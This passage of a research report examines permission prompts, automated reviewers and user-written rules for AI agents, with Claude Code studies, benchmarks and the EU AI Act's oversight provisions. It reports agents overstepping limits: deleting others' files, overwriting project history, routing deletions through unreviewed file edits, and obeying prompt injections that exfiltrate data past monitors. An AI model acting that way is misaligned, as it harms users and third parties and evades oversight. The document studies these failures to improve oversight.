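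Anthropic's developer platform has a limit on revocation like the one in two of the research systems. According to Anthropic, changes to an agent's tool settings apply only to sessions started afterwards. A developer who removes a tool may therefore also have to end any running sessions to stop them from using it.

A newer feature prompts users less often, but at better points. When Claude works in a shared channel and first needs one of a user's own connected services, it privately asks that user for access. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*, choosing "Allow" starts the work in auto mode, but Claude still checks with the user before posting the result where others can see it.

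### Do people read approval prompts?

Anthropic argues for automated review on the grounds that people stop reading permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If 97 per cent of the requests are for harmless commands, a user who reads them carefully will approve 97 per cent of them. Rejecting a plan is also a different decision from rejecting a command, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants.

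What people do to avoid the prompts is better evidence. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, and such programs can do almost anything. Without automated review, these users would often have no review at all.

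Experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, and the reason is unclear. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported from an Anthropic study in February that new users let everything through automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. The study itself, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

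Anthropic tested more directly whether users read permission prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 prompts.

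Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 with auto mode alone to 943, so in this experiment human approval of every action would have added almost nothing to automated review.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. But they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer who sees a command to delete her own company's database will probably pay more attention. The result is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a long run of prompts, though the exact figure may not apply to people working on their own systems.

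Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

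### How automated review decides

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, because users can inspect and undo those changes later. The reviewing model checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reasons about those actions. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

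The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. It therefore can't be persuaded to approve an action by the agent's explanations or by text on a web page. But the reviewer may not know what a command refers to. If the agent asks to cancel a numbered job on a shared computer, the reviewer can't see the list that shows who owns each job.

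Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. In one case, it treated an employee's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

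Anthropic concedes in the same post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the user hasn't said where to stop

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on the kind of request that Anthropic had found difficult. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The goal of each task is clear, but the request does not specify exactly which jobs or files it covers. An answer key lists the ones the agent may change.

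Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond the answer key, partly because 36.8 per cent of all actions never reached the reviewer. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often got the same effect by editing a project file, and Claude Code doesn't review those edits. Even among the 160 actions it judged, the reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of those that went beyond the answer key.

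Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products in November, after Anthropic had improved auto mode. They report in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the reviewers still approved 54 per cent of the actions that went too far in Claude Code, 93 per cent in Codex and 80 per cent in Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Claude Code figure comes from only 24 such actions, so it is only weak evidence of an improvement on April's 70 per cent.

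In one example, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approves. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, a limit the user never stated. Of the 143 actions that went too far across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

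It is a little unfair to call these the reviewer's mistakes, because the rule was not available to it. Stronger reviewing models didn't solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues used a more capable model for Claude Code's reviews, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23.

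Adding the missing rule to the request worked much better. One such rule said that the agent may delete only files owned by a particular user. With these rules, the reviewers' miss rate on the same actions fell to between 8 and 26 per cent, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents reran all the tasks with the rules included, none proposed an action that exceeded its authority.

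| What the reviewer had to judge | Share missed by Claude Code's review |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Real actions that went further than employees wanted | 17% |
| Actions beyond an unstated limit, April 2026 | 70% |
| Actions beyond an unstated limit, November 2026 | 54% |
| The November actions, with the limit stated | 8% |

These results mostly support Anthropic's comparison with an inattentive human, but only for commands that are dangerous no matter who runs them. When the danger depends on what the user meant, the user has information that no reviewer has. Alice would know at once that she didn't want to delete Carol's files, if she read the prompt and it said whose files they were.

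Vague requests are common, and agents tend to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs on deliberately underspecified tasks. Asking the user to state the limits would help, but the limits Yang and colleagues used came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete. A real user would have to think of the limits before seeing what the agent was about to do.

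A reviewer can also set aside a limit stated in a request, because the limit is still an instruction. Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. With the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. For nearly all of these approvals, its reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. That may be a reasonable way to judge risk, but Carol would still temporarily lose her files because an agent had decided they were recoverable.

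### Attacks on the agent

Automated review looks better against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without review, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The effect of review is easier to see in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and about 6 per cent with automated review. Those results date from July, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

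Another company, Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode at first missed 12 per cent of them. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, the share it missed fell to 7 per cent.

But giving a reviewer more information can make it easier to attack, so Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see what tools return. To measure the effect of leaving out these results, Yang and colleagues gave nine models a clear limit and asked them to judge job-cancellation requests that exceeded it. The models missed 4 per cent of these requests when they saw the tools' results, but 60 per cent when they didn't, because the command contained only a job number.

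Users can set firmer limits with permission rules, which Claude Code applies before the reviewer checks an action. In auto mode, it ignores very broad rules that would let the agent run any code. The rules match commands, so Alice can forbid the agent to cancel any jobs at all, but a rule that protects only Carol's jobs would have to list their numbers.

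## An experiment on rules written by users

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox as an early warning. It compares per-action approval, automated review and rules that users write in advance. People who wrote their own rules let through the most unrequested actions.

### A simulated day with an assistant

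The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The session took about eleven minutes, including the questionnaires. Eleven of the actions were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

- In the approval group, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
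- In the review group, 44 people decided only the actions that a model referred to them. The model let eight actions run and referred ten, including all seven overreach actions.
- In the rules group, 35 people first wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five actions outside these categories, all part of the day's tasks, ran automatically.

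Yan fixed the model's decisions and each action's category beforehand. The review group's reviewer therefore never missed overreach, unlike the reviewers Yang and colleagues tested on coding agents.

| | Approval | Review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

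After adjustment for differences between actions, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the review group (3.2 to 25.8). This means the rules group allowed roughly one extra unrequested action per person. Yan also ran a stricter test because any of the six comparisons could look significant by chance. Under that test, the difference from the approval group remained statistically significant, but the difference from the review group narrowly did not. All three groups allowed nearly all the requested actions.

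The rules group answered fewer prompts than the approval group but did not reliably save time. Judging from Yan's totals, its members spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds writing rules. They would have to write the rules only once, so they might save time over a longer period.

Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between them. These reports offer limited reassurance, because someone in the rules group couldn't know that people in another group were blocking more. *Looks Fine to Me* found a similar gap between confidence and performance when 36 people worked with a coding agent. They readily noticed visible failures, but were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no error.

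### Most rules postponed the decision

Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules. Yan's counts work out as follows:

| Rule about | Automatic | Ask | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 31 | 3 |
| Sending or publishing | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| Deleting | 5 | 29 | 1 |
| Private information | 2 | 23 | 10 |

An "ask" rule requires the user's approval for each action in one category. The user writes the rule in advance but still has to decide on each action as it comes up. Only 26 rules settled decisions in advance.

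Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The rule about deletion, for example, covered both moving a promotional email to the trash, which was part of the day's tasks, and permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which was not. But this doesn't explain why 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information. Both actions under that rule were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with any task, though participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rule.

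The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "automatic" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 triggered a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

The rules group's weaker protection came from how people responded to the prompts. If they had approved overreach at the same rate as the approval group, about 40 per cent, only 80 of those 199 actions would have run. Adding the 15 automatic ones gives 95 out of 245, so the group would have blocked 61 per cent of overreach, slightly more than the approval group did.

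### Three of the seven actions

The table shows how often each overreach action ran. The third column covers only the people in the rules group who saw a prompt for the action, and the last column covers the whole group, including those whose rules had already determined whether the action ran.

| Action | Approval group | Review group | Rules group, when asked | Rules group, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
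| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% | 94% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 57% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% | 63% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 49% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 57% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 54% |

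Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. The call was outside the assigned task, but many people would be pleased if an assistant thought of it, so counting it as a failure of control is hard to defend.

Comparing only the people who saw a prompt can be misleading, as the results for bank transactions show. In the rules group, 15 of the 23 people who saw the prompt approved (65 per cent), compared with 12 of 34 in the approval group (35 per cent). However, ten others in the rules group had already chosen "never" for private information, and they were probably the people most likely to refuse. Another two had allowed such access automatically. Counting all 35 people, the assistant read the transactions of 17 (49 per cent). This is still above the approval group's rate, but the gap is less than half as large.

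The timesheet shows the opposite risk, as 22 of the 35 people lost it. Seventeen of the 29 who saw the prompt approved the deletion, and another five had let the assistant delete things automatically. Those five may have been thinking of junk mail, but their rule also covered permanent deletions.

Yan can't explain why people who had written rules approved more. They may have relaxed because they felt their rules already protected them. They may also have seen "ask" as a promise to consider each request on its merits, and a $12 insurance policy is easy to accept on its merits. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing the same prompts to people who had not written the rules behind them.

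### How much weight the result can bear

Participants could not lose money or have real messages read. People would probably be more careful with their own bank accounts, so the approval rates are a poor guide to real use. The comparison between the three groups is more reliable because none of them risked a real loss, although real losses might change how people write rules more than how they answer prompts.

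Yan initially assigned participants at random, but later added people only to the rules group to bring its size closer to the others. These late additions made up 19 of the group's 35 participants. Excluding them leaves only 16 people in the rules group, but that group still blocked 25 points less than the approval group and 19 points less than the review group, so the late additions didn't create the gap.

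Yan is also the study's only author, and wrote the script that labelled some actions as overreach. Registering the analysis plan beforehand and releasing the records make it harder to select a convenient result, but the labels are still debatable. The most doubtful label is the one for the call to the airport. Without that call, the groups blocked 68, 60 and 45 per cent of overreach, so the rules group does slightly worse by comparison.

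A more basic objection is that people may have wanted the insurance or the lounge pass, and an agent that asks before buying something useful is still under its user's control. To separate the task from the user's preferences, Yan asked participants beforehand how they wanted the assistant to handle similar actions. The rules group's outcomes matched these answers no better than the review group's did. Participants who had answered "never" later saw a prompt for that kind of overreach in 56 cases and approved it in 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but their rules did not keep them to their earlier answers.

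The study shows that people can write their own rules and still get less protection than they would from answering every prompt. It can't show that writing rules in itself makes people less careful, because it compares three complete designs that differ in both when people decide and how many prompts they see.

### When software has to recognise a deletion

In the experiment, each action came with the correct category. A real system has to determine the category itself, and a tool's name often doesn't make the consequences of using it clear. Like Progent, Yan's program checks tool calls against rules, but a language model first labels each tool based on its name, description and inputs, and the program then applies the user's rule for that label.

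Yan tested this separately on tools that three people had labelled by hand. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model matched the main human label 90 per cent of the time, but the full set of labels only 69 per cent. If a tool can both send and delete, for example, and the model labels it only as sending, a rule against deletion would not block it.

In Yan's simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Referring the model's least confident answers to the user reduced the share that could run without review to 11 per cent, but raised the share of unnecessary prompts from 4 to 7 per cent. Referral couldn't catch tools that the model had confidently mislabelled.

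Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate might be lower in ordinary use. It could also be higher if someone wrote a tool description to mislead the model, which Yan did not test. Because the model labels each tool rather than each call, harmless and dangerous uses of the same tool get the same label. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. A "never" rule that depends on such labels is weaker than one of Progent's rules, which name the forbidden tool directly.

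### Turning one decision into a rule

If people won't commit to broad rules in advance, an agent could suggest narrower ones based on what they approve, as Yan also proposes. Someone who keeps approving messages to the same person could confirm a rule that allows those messages, while messages to anyone new would still need approval.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing designs like this and tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. No design did best everywhere. Input from users could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the results showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

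An example from Brigham and colleagues suggests why. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. Suppose the user recognises a cousin and approves, and the assistant turns this into a rule to share family events with relatives who ask. The next person who claims to be a relative may get the details without the user seeing the request. A rule that named the cousin would be safer but would spare the user fewer prompts.

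Simulated users can show how each design responds to a given pattern of answers, but not how often real people answer that way. Yan's experiment adds this evidence. Most of the people the assistant asked in the rules group let it read their bank transactions. A system that learned from these approvals might soon read bank transactions without asking.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. An assistant that learned from either group's approvals could treat careless ones as standing permission. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) uses a model to predict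 users' choices, but notes that people would still need to make some decisions and revoke some permissions.

### Fatigue and uninformative prompts

Approval fatigue probably doesn't explain Yan's result. The approval group saw eighteen prompts and the review group saw ten, with the same seven overreach actions in each set. If the extra harmless prompts had tired people, the approval group should have let more overreach through than the review group, but it let through slightly less. Eighteen prompts is a short session, though, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code refused far fewer dangerous commands after fifty prompts.

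There are also signs of fatigue over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8 per cent in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents may have been writing better code, and the study had no direct measure of its quality.

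The content of approval prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that file.

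*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

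Eighty volunteers, twenty for each kind of prompt, judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
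| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether organising that information also helped, since the adjusted difference between the last two prompts could plausibly have been zero. The groups were small, and half the requests were harmful, a far higher share than a real user would see. Still, the results suggest that some careless approvals come from prompts that leave out what the user needs to know.

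Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the rules group's average of 10.9 prompts per simulated day would take about six minutes. Few people would keep that up for long, so good prompts work best when rules already cover most other decisions.

### Rules that would have settled more

In Yan's simulation, "never" rules stopped everything they covered, including 11 actions that the tasks required. If all 35 participants had forbidden access to private information, the group would have blocked 54 per cent of overreach instead of 40, without hindering their tasks. The results contradict the assumption that people who can write rules will use them to restrain the agent, but they don't show that enforced policies fail.

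Narrower rules might have made it easier to commit to a decision, but only if they limited the right thing. A budget that allowed the requested $35 airport ride would also have allowed either of the unrequested purchases, a $25 lounge pass and $12 insurance. A list of permitted sellers could have allowed the ride and blocked the other two.

For messages, a contact list would have allowed all three that the tasks required and blocked both overreach actions. The required messages went to the dinner host, the user's roommate and a colleague, while the overreach actions were a call to the airport and a public post. Most people could write that list before the day began, and software could check each recipient without guessing what the user meant.

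Software can also enforce limits based on where information came from, if it keeps track of that origin. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor to block actions without consulting anyone. The user's instruction to send only summary totals had become a rule that settled the decision in advance. With one agent, blocking reduced harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100.

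An interface could also show more clearly what "ask" leaves undecided. Yan suggests giving users examples of actions that would trigger a prompt and estimating how often they would be prompted. For reversible actions, the agent could wait for a short countdown before acting, giving the user time to cancel.

The experiment covered only one day, and participants wrote their rules before seeing what the assistant would do. After a week, someone might know that their assistant keeps trying to buy lounge passes and add a rule against it. A longer trial could show whether people make such changes or just keep answering the prompts.

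## The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight

A careless approval in Yan's experiment harmed nobody, but when an organisation uses AI to choose employees or assess borrowers, careless supervision can deprive other people of a job or a loan. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require such organisations to have competent people oversee the system. Article 14 sets out what the overseers must be able to do, and Article 26 lists the organisation's duties.

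The Act uses "deployer" differently from OpenAI's white paper. The company that builds an agent and offers it to others, which Shavit and colleagues call the deployer, is usually the "provider" under the Act. The Act's deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, such as an employer that buys a tool for sorting job applications. The definition, which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes, excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity".

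### Which systems Article 14 covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, and need an independent assessment. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex III list as exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it through a formal procedure.

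Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What overseers must be able to do

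The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Providers can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

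Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job. It uses an agent to read the CVs, rank the applicants, email rejections to the bottom 300 and arrange interviews with some of the rest. Article 14 lists five things that the agent's overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Ability | What it could mean for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Knowing that it handles career breaks badly, and noticing if it rejects everyone who took one |
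| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Remembering that a score of 92 out of 100 can be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing whether the score predicts performance or measures similarity to the job description |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviewing someone it ranked last |
| Intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | Stopping the rejections, with a record of those already sent |

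The requirement about over-reliance is the weakest of the five, since a recruiter can know that people tend to rely too much on an AI's rankings and still accept every one. The requirement for a safe halt resembles the graceful shutdown described in OpenAI's white paper. Reversing an agent's work may be harder than stopping it. The company can apologise to someone it rejected by mistake, but by then that person may have taken another job.

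Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control. The article also doesn't explicitly require that overseers be able to set limits in advance or change them later. A provider could offer such limits as one of its oversight measures, but a system with good monitoring and a stop button might comply without them.

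### What deployers must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A trainee who has to accept every recommendation the agent makes would presumably not qualify. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

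Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people must also tell those people.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 are law, but nobody has to comply with them yet.

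Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A company could start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and remain exempt until it made such a change. Few agents stay the same for long, though, and replacing the underlying model may well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

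### What the Commission has said about agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, so the existing rules apply. An agent with a high-risk purpose will have to meet Article 14 like any other high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says an agent will "typically" be an AI system, because "agent" has no legal definition. MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that this prompted questions about whether agents always qualify.

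Under the draft guidelines, several components that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system, and the guidelines explicitly apply this rule to agentic AI. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. Those guidelines will probably matter more for agents than the current draft, because the draft covers only which systems are high-risk.

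### The agent that screens applicants

The hiring agent is clearly high-risk. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, even though they may overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. A system that only schedules interviews is exempt, but the provider couldn't get an exemption by splitting the hiring agent into a ranking module and a scheduling module, since the two serve the same purpose.

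The provider decides which controls a hiring agent has. The employer chooses who uses them, and a recruiter may then override or stop the agent on the employer's behalf. The agent acts for the employer, so the employer is its user and does gain some control. From December 2027, employers should be able to expect hiring agents that their staff can override and stop, because the Act places a duty on providers that public authorities enforce. The Act also gives employers duties. Unlike Alice, who may ignore her calendar agent for a month, an employer must keep its hiring agent supervised.

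The applicants bear most of the consequences but get no controls over the system. Under Article 26, the employer only has to tell them that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Oversight under the Act also has a different purpose from user control. If a manager tells the agent to reject everyone over fifty, a mechanism that enforces the user's wishes would let the rejections through, but an overseer whose job is to protect fundamental rights should stop them.

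Candidates may use agents too. The draft guidelines say that a tool for tailoring a candidate's CV, or for ranking vacancies by how well they suit the candidate, is not high-risk, partly because the candidate starts and manages its use, outside the employer's control. This is a sensible way to separate the candidate's tools from the employer's, but it assumes that candidates control their tools and does nothing to ensure that they do. Article 14 wouldn't require a job-hunting agent to have a stop button or to let its user limit what it sends to employers.

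### The agent that books a holiday

Suppose Alice now uses her travel agent to book a family holiday. Annex III doesn't mention travel booking, so Article 14 doesn't apply. Alice isn't a deployer either, because the trip is private. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, also exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations. She therefore doesn't have to keep logs or train herself as an overseer, but Article 14 gives her no right to control the agent. The company behind the agent still decides whether she can set a spending limit, change it or stop a purchase. If she were travelling for work, her employer could be the deployer, but the agent still wouldn't be high-risk.

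The answer might be different for a general assistant that also books travel. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too, so it would have to design the assistant for effective oversight. Alice might get a stop button because someone else could use the same assistant to screen job applicants. The provider could avoid this requirement by clearly excluding high-risk uses in its terms, advertising and instructions, as long as it didn't promote them anyway.

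Other rules may still protect Alice. Since August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have covered agents intended to interact with people, which could include one that phones a hotel. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that providers of agents may have to follow, including laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. Some of these could help Alice if her agent leaks her passport details or causes damage, but the Act's oversight rules do not give her authority over it.

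### Can a person follow the agent's work?

Even where Article 14 applies, a person may not be able to provide the oversight it calls for. *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (Passi, September 2025) argues that effective oversight of agents is currently infeasible. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can make errors at both stages. Its work is hard to observe, and whether a decision was right depends on the context.

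For example, a company might ask the hiring agent to find the best engineers. The agent plans to favour recent experience, so it marks down a woman who spent last year on maternity leave. The plan sounds reasonable. A recruiter who sees only the final ranking would have no reason to suspect the plan or the lower mark.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, make a similar case after studying how scientists oversee agents. They identify three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent. Each requires skill, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep that skill by practising the work that the system now does for them. A recruiter who hasn't read a full pile of applications for two years may no longer recognise a good one that the agent has missed. People can also approve too much even when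 the task is simple, as Yan's participants did.

The best reply to Passi's argument is that Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, and doesn't require anyone to follow every step. If nobody can oversee a particular hiring agent, the provider is not allowed to sell it for hiring in that form. On this reading, Passi's argument is a reason to redesign such agents or keep them out of high-risk uses, but it doesn't undermine the requirement.

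The hiring agent could, for instance, hold its 300 rejections for a day while a recruiter reads 30 of them, chosen at random. If one rejection in ten is wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is about:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The recruiter could then halt the whole batch without watching the agent work. Rare mistakes would often get through, since at an error rate of one in a hundred the recruiter would have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding one. The recruiter also has to recognise a bad rejection, so the objection about lost skill still applies.

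The reply depends on how strictly authorities interpret "effectively". The technical standards are late, and providers are the first to assess whether their own systems are high-risk. If authorities are lenient, a provider might satisfy them with a stop button and a warning about over-reliance, and Passi's criticism would apply in full.

### Singapore's guidance and the British prime minister's call

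In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to set limits in advance on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to choose points at which a person must approve its actions. It also recommends technical controls throughout the agent's lifecycle, and information and training for its users.

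The advice on limits is closer to enforceable policies than anything in Article 14, but the framework is voluntary and leaves the organisation to set the limits. A user like Alice should learn what her agent can do and how to use it responsibly, but may not be able to change the agent's permissions. NIST's project on agent identity also starts with organisations and leaves consumers for later.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a much broader demand on 30 November 2026, calling on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. This was a political statement and creates no duties for companies or rights for users. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, and has suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law.

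Burnham warned about AI that improves itself without human direction. "Control" here means people's collective control over the technology. Countries could agree on such control and still leave a traveller unable to set a spending limit on the agent that books her flights.
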